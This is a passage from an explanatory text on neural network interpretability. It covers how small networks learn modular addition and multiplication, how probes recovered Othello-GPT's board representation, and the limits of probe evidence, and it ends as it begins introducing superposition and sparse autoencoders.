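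Finally, a feature should appear again when the analysis is repeated with different inputs or a different method. Chapagai and colleagues found that three ways of scoring pixels often disagreed about the same network, which is a good reason not to trust any one of them alone. Repeating the analysis on a network trained from another seed is a separate test, because a feature missing from the second network may still be real in the first. Similarly, an adversarial example that fools only one network still exposes a real weakness in that network.

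## Modular addition, where the features were recovered in full

Networks trained on chest X-rays may use cues that nobody has thought of, so it is hard to know when a list of their features is complete. Researchers have come much closer to a complete list for small networks trained on modular addition. They found features that no developer had supplied, wrote formulas for them, and checked that the network still worked when the formulas replaced the features.

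The task is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. For two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, (a + b) mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by the modulus p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2.

The network receives each number as a separate symbol, and the answer is one of p symbols. Nothing in the input shows that the task is arithmetic, or even that 5 comes after 4. Renaming all the symbols consistently would leave the problem unchanged.

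### Memorizing first, generalizing later

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, with one layer of attention and 512 neurons, to add pairs of numbers modulo p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, so it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

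This late jump is an example of grokking, which Power and colleagues (2022) were the first to report, according to Nanda and colleagues. The jump shows that the network had found some rule, since it had never seen 70% of the answers. But many rules give the same answers, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which one the network found.

### The recovered algorithm

The network learned to add using trigonometry. It places the numbers around a circle, adds them by rotation, and finds the answer at the resulting angle, doing this at several frequencies. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next turns by the angle w_k = 2πk/p, so frequency 1 puts the numbers around the circle in order, and frequency 2 moves two places at a time.

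The network first looks up each symbol in a learned table, called the embedding, which gives a list of 128 numbers. The list for the first input, a, contains cos(w_k·a) and sin(w_k·a), and the list for the second input, b, contains the same functions of b.

The second step combines them using two identities from school trigonometry. Write A for the angle w_k·a and B for the angle w_k·b, so that A + B is the angle for the sum, w_k(a + b):

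cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

These identities involve products, which a weighted sum cannot compute. Attention provides some of these products by multiplying one quantity computed from the inputs by another, and the neurons provide the rest.

In the third step, the network gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(w_k(a + b − c))

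Each cosine equals cos(w_k(a + b))·cos(w_k·c) + sin(w_k(a + b))·sin(w_k·c). For a fixed c, this is a weighted sum of the two quantities from the second step, so the network's last layer can compute it. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer. The network doesn't have to divide by p to find the remainder, because adding a multiple of p to a + b only adds whole turns to the angle.

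Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. At frequency 1, the embedding gives the cosine and sine (−0.223, −0.975) for a and (−0.901, −0.434) for b. The identities turn these into (−0.223, 0.975), which is the point for the number 2. The scores are:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
| **2** | **1.000** | **1.000** | **2.000** |
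| 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |
| 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.623. Frequency 2 gives the same scores in a different order, so its highest-scoring wrong answers are 5 and 6 instead of 1 and 3. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the right answer a score of 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers 0.401. With all three available frequencies, the right answer would score 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

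Extra frequencies matter more for a large modulus. With p = 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 at any single frequency, so a little noise could rank it above the correct answer. For example, frequency 14 gives 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8. But Nanda and colleagues point out that frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.990, so adding the scores rules it out. An answer wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies, but a third frequency, 52, lowers its total.

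### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns in the trained network. A Fourier transform writes any list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list of 113 numbers has 56 available frequencies, and an arbitrary list would usually need all of them. Only six were substantially present in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

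Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the weights from the neurons to the scores with an error of less than 0.55%. Under the algorithm, the activations along those directions should follow cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)), and these formulas explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the activations.

The third line of evidence came from single neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula of sines and cosines of one frequency, and their products, explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

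Finally, the researchers intervened on the network. The loss on this task is higher when the network gives the right answer less probability, and guessing evenly among the 113 symbols would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace all the scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w_k(a + b − c)) | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
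| Remove every other frequency from the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten predicted directions from the activations | 5.27 |

The second and last rows are the most persuasive. Replacing most of the neurons with formulas has almost no effect, while removing the ten directions makes the network do worse than guessing. Replacing the scores with a formula even lowered the loss, which suggests that what the formula leaves out is mostly noise.

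"In full" needs some qualification. The formulas did not replace the activations of the other 79 neurons. They also describe what the neurons output better than they explain how rectified units produce products of waves. The frequencies are specific to one run. Four networks trained from other seeds used the same algorithm, but with three or four key frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

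### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back and tracked them during training. They removed the five frequencies from the scores to see how much the network still relied on memorized answers, and removed everything else to see how well the trigonometry worked by itself.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs and barely used the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric part grew while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Weight decay then removed most of what remained of the memorized solution, and the loss on unseen pairs dropped. The features therefore developed gradually, mostly before the sudden improvement. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions, and with enough training data they generalized without a delay.

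He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network on 75% of the pairs for p = 23 and describe the stages slightly differently, with two stages of generalization after memorization. In the first, fitting the data and weight decay both shape the features, and in the second weight decay dominates. During memorization, the network first learned pairs whose mirror image was also in the training data, such as (3, 8) and (8, 3). Its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero before it learned them too.

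### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that similar networks can use the circle differently. They gave the name "clock" to the algorithm described above. They then trained a transformer for p = 59 with constant attention, so it could add the two embeddings but not use attention to multiply them. This network also put the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy, using a method they called the "pizza".

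The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the points for a and b, which lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network therefore needs to find out which line the midpoint is closest to, or in other words which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two rectified units can make an absolute value. The resulting score is

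|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and it is small when they are nearly opposite each other on the circle, since their midpoint is then close to the centre. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the right answer scores 0.901 for the pair (5, 4) but only 0.223 for (6, 3), although both pairs sum to 2 modulo 7. At frequency 2, the right answer for (6, 3) scores 0.901. Using several frequencies therefore helps a pizza network in another way, because the right answer for a pair may score low at one frequency but high at another.

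To test this, Zhong and colleagues kept one circle in the embedding and deleted the rest. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. With one circle, that network was right on only 32.8% of pairs. With three circles, it was right on 91.4%, while the clock network was right on all pairs.

They then varied the strength of attention between constant and normal. Strong attention usually produced clocks and weak attention usually produced pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks. Some networks may mix the two methods, with a clock on one circle and a pizza on another.

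Many networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings by a strict criterion, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. A correct account of the first network would therefore have been misleading if applied to the rest.

### Is it all one algorithm?

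*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and ordinary multilayer networks all carry out one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

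A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be split into smaller factors like this, so the networks would have to approximate. According to McCracken and colleagues, the neurons of one frequency respond to groups of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. The network combines the groups from different frequencies, and the right answer is the number they have in common. In the example with p = 7, the numbers closest to 2 are 1 and 3 at frequency 1, and 5 and 6 at frequency 2, so the groups {1, 2, 3} and {2, 5, 6} overlap only at 2.

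The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. By its formula, six randomly chosen frequencies for a modulus of 113 give at least a 90% chance that the right answer will outscore every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus ten times as large, eight frequencies are enough. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically.

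McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers and many training settings. In the first layer, they could replace each neuron's total input with simple waves, usually without losing accuracy. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact remainders. But one-layer networks without a trainable embedding learned every available frequency. Adding an embedding or another layer reduced the number to a handful, and they do not know why.

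Their account summarizes well what these networks have in common, but clocks and pizzas still differ, because only the pizza works poorly on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail one wants. Predicting which pairs a damaged network will get wrong requires distinguishing the two.

There is a similar disagreement about other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalized the clock to any finite group, a finite set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Matrices replace the sines and cosines. In one network trained to combine rearrangements, two of the predicted patterns explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and using only those two reduced the loss by 70%. Different networks learned features from the same family,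 but which ones they learned varied with the seed.

Stander and colleagues (2024) later examined networks trained in the same way and instead found circuits based on exact groupings of the rearrangements, according to McCracken and colleagues. Close fits and successful interventions may therefore not settle which algorithm a network uses, even on a task whose mathematics is completely known.

### Why training finds waves

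A network could presumably learn modular addition in other ways. To understand why training so often produces waves, He and colleagues studied the simplest case, a network with one hidden layer trained on every pair of inputs. With modulus p = 23 and 512 neurons, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights ended up as waves of a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

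The neurons start with random weights, which contain some of every frequency. Let α be the size of one frequency in a neuron's incoming weights and β its size in the outgoing weights. Each wave also has a phase, which says how far it is shifted along. The trained neurons all had an outgoing phase equal to twice the incoming one, so let D be the gap between the two sides of that relation. While the weights are small,

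rate of change of α = 2p·α·β·cos D

rate of change of β = p·α²·cos D

Training also shrinks D towards zero. Each frequency grows faster the larger it already is and the better its phases match, so a small early lead becomes a large one. Suppose two frequencies have perfectly matched phases and the usual balance between α and β (α = √2·β), but one starts at size 1 and the other at 0.9, in some tiny unit. The second is at 4.7 when the first reaches 10, and only at 8.3 when the first reaches 100.

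He and colleagues call this a competition inside each neuron, and compare the starting weights to lottery tickets. One frequency outgrows the rest, but at this stage the frequencies do not interfere with each other, since neither equation contains any other frequency. When He and colleagues trained on only part of the data, weight decay later removed most of what remained of the other frequencies.

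A single neuron's output is still a poor guide to the answer, because it contains other waves besides the useful one. With enough neurons and evenly spread phases, most of the unwanted parts cancel. For p = 23 and two different inputs x and y, the right answer then scores 10.5, the numbers 2x mod p and 2y mod p score 4.75, and every other number scores −1, up to a common factor. The two false peaks come from the pizza algorithm's weakness, but the right answer still scores more than twice as high as either.

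The proofs replace the rectifier with squaring and assume very small starting weights. An experiment makes the change of function less worrying. After training a network with rectifiers, He and colleagues swapped them for squaring without retraining, and the network still got every pair right. Cubing instead reduced accuracy to 3.6%, about the level of guessing. The rectifier max(0, z) is half of z plus half of |z|. The z term cancels across neurons, leaving the |z| term, which, like squaring, gives the same value for z and −z.

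*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same single-frequency pattern when the inputs are pairs of numbers, one added modulo 3 and the other modulo 5. But the pattern is not guaranteed. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves that a lone rectified neuron can switch off permanently during training and end with every frequency equally strong in its weights. Stronger versions of the counterexample, developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, include a neuron that stays on but memorizes a single pair. These failures occur with positive probability, though it may be small. A lone neuron also cannot solve the task, so the result limits how general the theory can be but casts little doubt on what happens in wide networks.

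Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. The equations of He and colleagues start by splitting the weights into waves, which presupposes that waves are relevant to modular addition. Wang and colleagues wanted to derive the waves from the training data instead.

For each first number a, they tabulate how often each second number b occurs with each answer c. If a = 2 and p = 7, then b = 0 goes with c = 2, b = 1 goes with c = 3, and so on, so the table describes a shift by two places. Other values of a give other shifts. A shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency, and waves are the basic patterns that every shift preserves in this way. In linear algebra, they are the eigenvectors that all the shift tables share. These tables drive the early changes in the weights, so each frequency develops separately.

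The objection is a fair point about explanation, but it doesn't make the earlier equations wrong. One can write any list of weights as a sum of waves, even if the task has nothing to do with waves. The new derivation adds a way to find the relevant patterns before looking at a trained network. Wang and colleagues also used it to predict the frequencies for XOR, which they found in experiments. The derivation also relies on small starting weights and on a task whose tables have simple shared patterns.

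In their experiments, weight decay also set a threshold that a neuron's growth had to exceed. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew had one dominant frequency. With 10% of the training labels randomized and no weight decay, the network fitted the wrong labels and failed on new pairs. With moderate weight decay, it learned the addition rule and did not fit the wrong labels.

### Multiplication in the wrong basis

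The choice of waves matters for finding features as well as for explaining them. Researchers had trained networks to multiply modulo a prime, applied the same Fourier transform to the embeddings, and found a little of every frequency. Multiplication therefore seemed to need a messier algorithm than addition.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that the mess came from the order in which the researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo a prime p, every number except zero is a power of a single suitable base. For p = 7 the base 3 works, and its powers, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Each number's exponent is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo p − 1. For example, 5 × 4 = 3⁵ × 3⁴ = 3⁹ modulo 7. Since 9 is 3 modulo 6, the product is 3³ = 6, which is the remainder when 20 is divided by 7.

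So a network could multiply by running a clock on the exponents. Its features would be waves in the exponent, but they would look irregular in numerical order. For p = 7, the slowest wave has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5 when the numbers are ordered by exponent. When the numbers are ordered from 1 to 6, the values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1.

Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113, with the same design and settings as the original addition network, and applied both transforms to it:

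| Measure | Ordinary (additive) order | Exponent (multiplicative) order |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding (0 = evenly spread, 1 = all in one frequency) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The two columns describe the same network in different ways. In follow-up experiments, Nguyen found similar results for ten primes and for about 80% of seeds with p = 113. The other runs, about a fifth, remain unexplained. The evidence consists of patterns in the weights and activations, without interventions like those on the addition network. But if the network did not use the exponents, 496 neurons would be very unlikely to line up with them.

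### What carries over to larger models

The standard of evidence is the most useful thing to carry over to other networks. Nanda and colleagues had a formula that predicted what the weights, neurons and scores would look like, and they could put much of it back into the network and measure the result. Few explanations of larger networks pass so many independent tests.

Parts of the circuit also appear in networks trained on somewhat larger tasks. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a network trained on compositional arithmetic had a neuron whose inputs almost perfectly matched a predicted wave of frequency 11. This makes it plausible that networks reuse such features when addition is only part of the task, though the comparison covers a single neuron.

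The way researchers found the features is much harder to copy. They knew exactly what function the network had learned, could run it on all 12,769 inputs, and had a century or more of mathematics suggesting which patterns to look for. For a task like judging whether an email is rude, nobody has a formula or a complete list of possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that even the small network took a lot of manual work to analyze, and that larger models combine more circuits, which are also bigger.

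The differences across seeds and architectures suggest that analysts will often have to study the particular model they care about. Chughtai and colleagues drew roughly this conclusion from their networks, which shared general principles but varied in their specific features.

The multiplication study is a more worrying precedent because a standard analysis had made the network's simple features look hopelessly complicated. Discrete logarithms were obvious to try once somebody considered the mathematics of multiplication. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows what the equivalent of discrete logarithms would be, so failing to find simple features is weak evidence that there are none.

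## Testing for a feature the analyst has already named

Outside tasks like modular addition, an analyst can usually only guess what features a network has learned. They might guess, for example, that a language model tracks whether a statement is true. A probe tests such guesses one named property at a time.

### How to build a probe

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network that reads sentences distinguishes nouns from other words. The analyst runs the network on many sentences, records one layer's activations at each word, and labels each word "noun" or "not a noun". The analyst then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations, keeping the network's own weights fixed, and tests the classifier on new sentences.

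A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum, so it looks for a direction. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of hidden units between the activations and the labels, so it is itself a small neural network.

In the loan example, a layer might have two neurons, one holding x₁ (the claimed type of work) and the other x₂ (the bank deposits). A linear probe for "the claim and the deposits agree" fails because no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ matches their product. A nonlinear probe with a few rectified units can get every case right, but only by doing the multiplication that the layer has not done.

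A successful linear probe therefore shows that the property can be recovered from a layer's activations with a single weighted sum, the same operation that neurons in the next layer apply to their inputs. A successful nonlinear probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to compute the property. If a linear probe fails, the property may still be present in another form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

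### A network that only saw lists of moves

The best-known use of probes involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so one can't read the discs' current colours directly from the list of moves.

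Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. They used 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move written as one of 60 symbols. Nothing in the data showed that the symbols stood for squares, or which squares were neighbours. Training reduced the share of top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. The network had not simply memorized games, because another network trained without the quarter of possible games that open with C5 had an error rate of only 0.02%.

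Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the error rates at the best layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did only slightly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its flexibility alone can't explain its success on the trained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

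To find out whether the network used this information, they intervened on the activations. They picked a disc, flipped its colour in the target board, and applied gradient descent to the activations instead of the weights:

new activations = old activations − α × (slope of the probe's loss with respect to the activations)

Here α is the step size, and the loss measures how far the probe's output is from the target board. They repeated the edit from the fourth layer to the last because later layers also use information from before the edit. For a target board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For another 1,000 boards that legal play could never produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second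 result is especially convincing because the network could not have memorized moves for boards that never occur.

### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with different labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was 99.6% accurate at the best layer. With black and white labels, a linear probe reached 75.0% and a nonlinear one 98.7%.

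Simple arithmetic explains all three numbers. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when c and t are equal, so the new label is m = c·t, and therefore c = m·t. If the activations contain one direction for m and another for t, a linear probe can recover m. But colour is the product of m and t, like x₁·x₂ in the loan example, so recovering it requires a nonlinear probe.

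The interventions became simpler too. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activations at each layer:

new activations = old activations + α × ("mine" direction for that square)

This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the gradient method did. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

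People watching a game see black and white discs, so the first analysts tested Othello-GPT for those labels. The network had learned a closely related property, whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. This property suits Othello-GPT because it predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both once one knows whose discs are whose. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) make this argument in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. In modular multiplication, too, listing the numbers in their usual order hid a simple pattern.

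If the first study had used only linear probes, its authors might have concluded that the network had no good representation of the board. A failed probe can mean that the property is absent, that the network represents it in another form, that the analyst should have tested for a slightly different property, or that the probe had too little training data.

Once researchers knew the right labels, further work was quick. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, says the core results took about 20 hours. The published study also found a direction that represents whether the latest move flipped a given disc. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that "mine", "yours" and "empty" probes also work on networks trained on several variants of the game. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and the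 owner as separate parts of the representation, instead of fitting unrelated probes for each square.

### How much a score is worth

To judge scores that sound high, such as the black-and-white linear probe's 75% accuracy, Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026) compares them with a floor, which is the accuracy one can get from a simple description of the input without using the network. For Othello, Garg tried three descriptions of the moves, each adding to the one before. None of them includes which discs have been flipped.

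| What the prediction uses | Black, white or empty | Mine, theirs or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor 1: move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Floor 2: also the last four moves and the distance to the latest | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Floor 3: also whether anyone has played on the square, who, and how long ago | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Nonlinear probe on the activations | 0.892 | 0.985 |

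The third floor describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The linear probe for black and white does worse than that, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks flips. A probe that recognized empty squares and guessed the colours of the discs would score about the same 0.745. Halfway through a game, 30 of the 64 squares, or 47%, are empty. Guessing the colour of the rest adds about 26%, for a total of 73%.

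The "mine" and "theirs" probe is far above every floor. A perfect score is possible, since the moves fully determine the board, so Garg also calculates how much of the gap between floor and perfection a probe closes:

share of the gap closed = (probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

Measured from the third floor, the linear probe closes 92% of the gap with the new labels, and the nonlinear probe closes 45% with the old ones. The 45% is probably too low, because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the earlier studies, and got a lower accuracy than they did. A description that roughly estimated flips would raise the floor, but it would have to be very good to explain an accuracy of 0.986.

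Floors also affect how to interpret probes of language models. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama 2 represents the locations of named places. For places around the world, the spelling of the names explains 61% of the variance in location, while the published probes explain 88% to 91%. For places in New York City, spelling explains 33% and the probes 22% to 36%, so those probes may have found little more than borough names and street numbers. Probes for whether a statement is true also give mixed results. On statements comparing two numbers, the wording alone gives up to 0.99 accuracy. But when Garg trained on those statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, wording did no better than chance, while the published probes reached 0.97.

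### When the probe does the work

A probe can also score highly because it has learned to compute the feature itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to the original Othello study, whose nonlinear probes might have computed the board from the moves. The later result with linear probes answers most of the objection, because a linear probe has no hidden units to simulate a game with.

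Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because the labels are random, a probe has to memorize them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

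The linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The nonlinear probe's high score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe did nearly as well on random labels. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on real parts of speech by only 0.1 points.

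*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a score on random labels depends only on the probe. To memorize a label for "dog", the probe must recognize the word from the activations, which is easier in some layers than in others. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate but less selective than those on its second, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity can therefore help flag a problem with a probe, but it is unreliable for comparing layers.

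Researchers still use probes and adapt the control to the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes outperformed it.

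### Information that the network does not use

Control tasks and baselines help show that a network encodes a property. To find out whether the network uses that property, researchers have to intervene on the network, and the results often differ from what the probe suggests.

Hazineh and colleagues showed this with Othello. In an eight-layer network, linear probes were about 99.5% accurate at the last two layers, but changing the network's representation of the board there had no effect on the predicted move. The network works out much of the board in the middle layers and had probably finished using it by the last two. In one-layer networks, a linear probe also found the board, but interventions did not change the predictions as expected. Those networks still chose legal moves at least about 95% of the time, so they must have relied on something else.

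Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets, as in ([{}]). Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions the probes found did not reduce accuracy. But when the researchers blocked the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link.

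Other interventions in the same study suggest that the directions help determine where attention goes, so those networks may use depth at least some of the time.

Larger models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a truth probe on Google's nine-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. Removing components that both the probe and the model used changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of components that only the probe used changed 6%, and removing random components changed 1%. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on Qwen3 14B could often identify which broader concept a word belonged to, but that editing the directions they found only weakly affected the model's predictions.

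There is much better evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computes the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, but intervening on the board representation at that stage still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may have a shortcut for nearly full boards and still use the board in later layers to refine its answer.

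### From the board to neurons, and to other models

If the network uses "mine" and "theirs" to choose moves, some neurons should respond to particular arrangements of discs. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the owner of each square, the latest move and the discs just flipped. A path through a tree might check that C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, a diagonal that makes C0 a legal move. In one of the later layers, the trees explained over 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

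They tested these descriptions by switching off the neurons for one pattern that made a square legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern applied, compared with 8% where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons do something close to what the trees describe, but in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must support it too.

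Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. They removed the directions their probes had found in one layer, then trained new linear probes. The new probes were 33% accurate, down from 99.4% and no better than guessing among three labels. They take this to mean that the representation is unique. The result rules out a second copy that a linear probe could read, but linear probes can miss a nonlinear copy, as the first Othello study shows.

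Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the synthetic games, each model made an illegal move its top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard looked for a mapping that would line up one model's activations with another's, instead of probing for the board. The aligned activations had similarities of 69% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide.

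That conclusion goes too far. The compared models had learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained on synthetic games still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Similar activations also don't reveal which features the models share. Two models could have similar activations because both record recent moves. The study shows that many architectures can learn to predict legal moves, but a "mine" and "theirs" probe on the fully trained models would have tested more directly whether they represent the board.

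Other researchers doubt that these networks mainly learn the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found that when Othello models generalize from a small amount of new information, they rely more on the set of legal next moves than on the board. This fits with the models' shortcuts late in the game and with a training objective that rewards only legal moves.

The training games also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. That network sometimes accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another, even though both openings led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not show this inconsistency. Cao and colleagues infer that a network can have near-perfect probe scores and legal moves while mostly memorizing sequences. The championship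 network is a poor example of this, because its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time in the original study and the best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong.

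## Searching for unnamed features with sparse autoencoders

A probe can only test for a property that somebody has already thought of. To list what a layer represents without guessing first, researchers began by looking at individual neurons. Many are hard to name because they respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions one in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

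A feature can also be a direction that combines many neurons, like the "mine" and "yours" directions found by the Othello probes. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how polysemantic neurons led researchers to search for directions instead. An older method, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which activations vary most, but it can't return more directions than the layer has neurons, and the layer may have more features than that.

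### Three features in two neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The features then interfere with each other, so this works well only if few of them are active at once.

Suppose two neurons have to store three features, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). To keep the arithmetic short, let the neurons take negative values too. The features get directions that point to the corners of a triangle:

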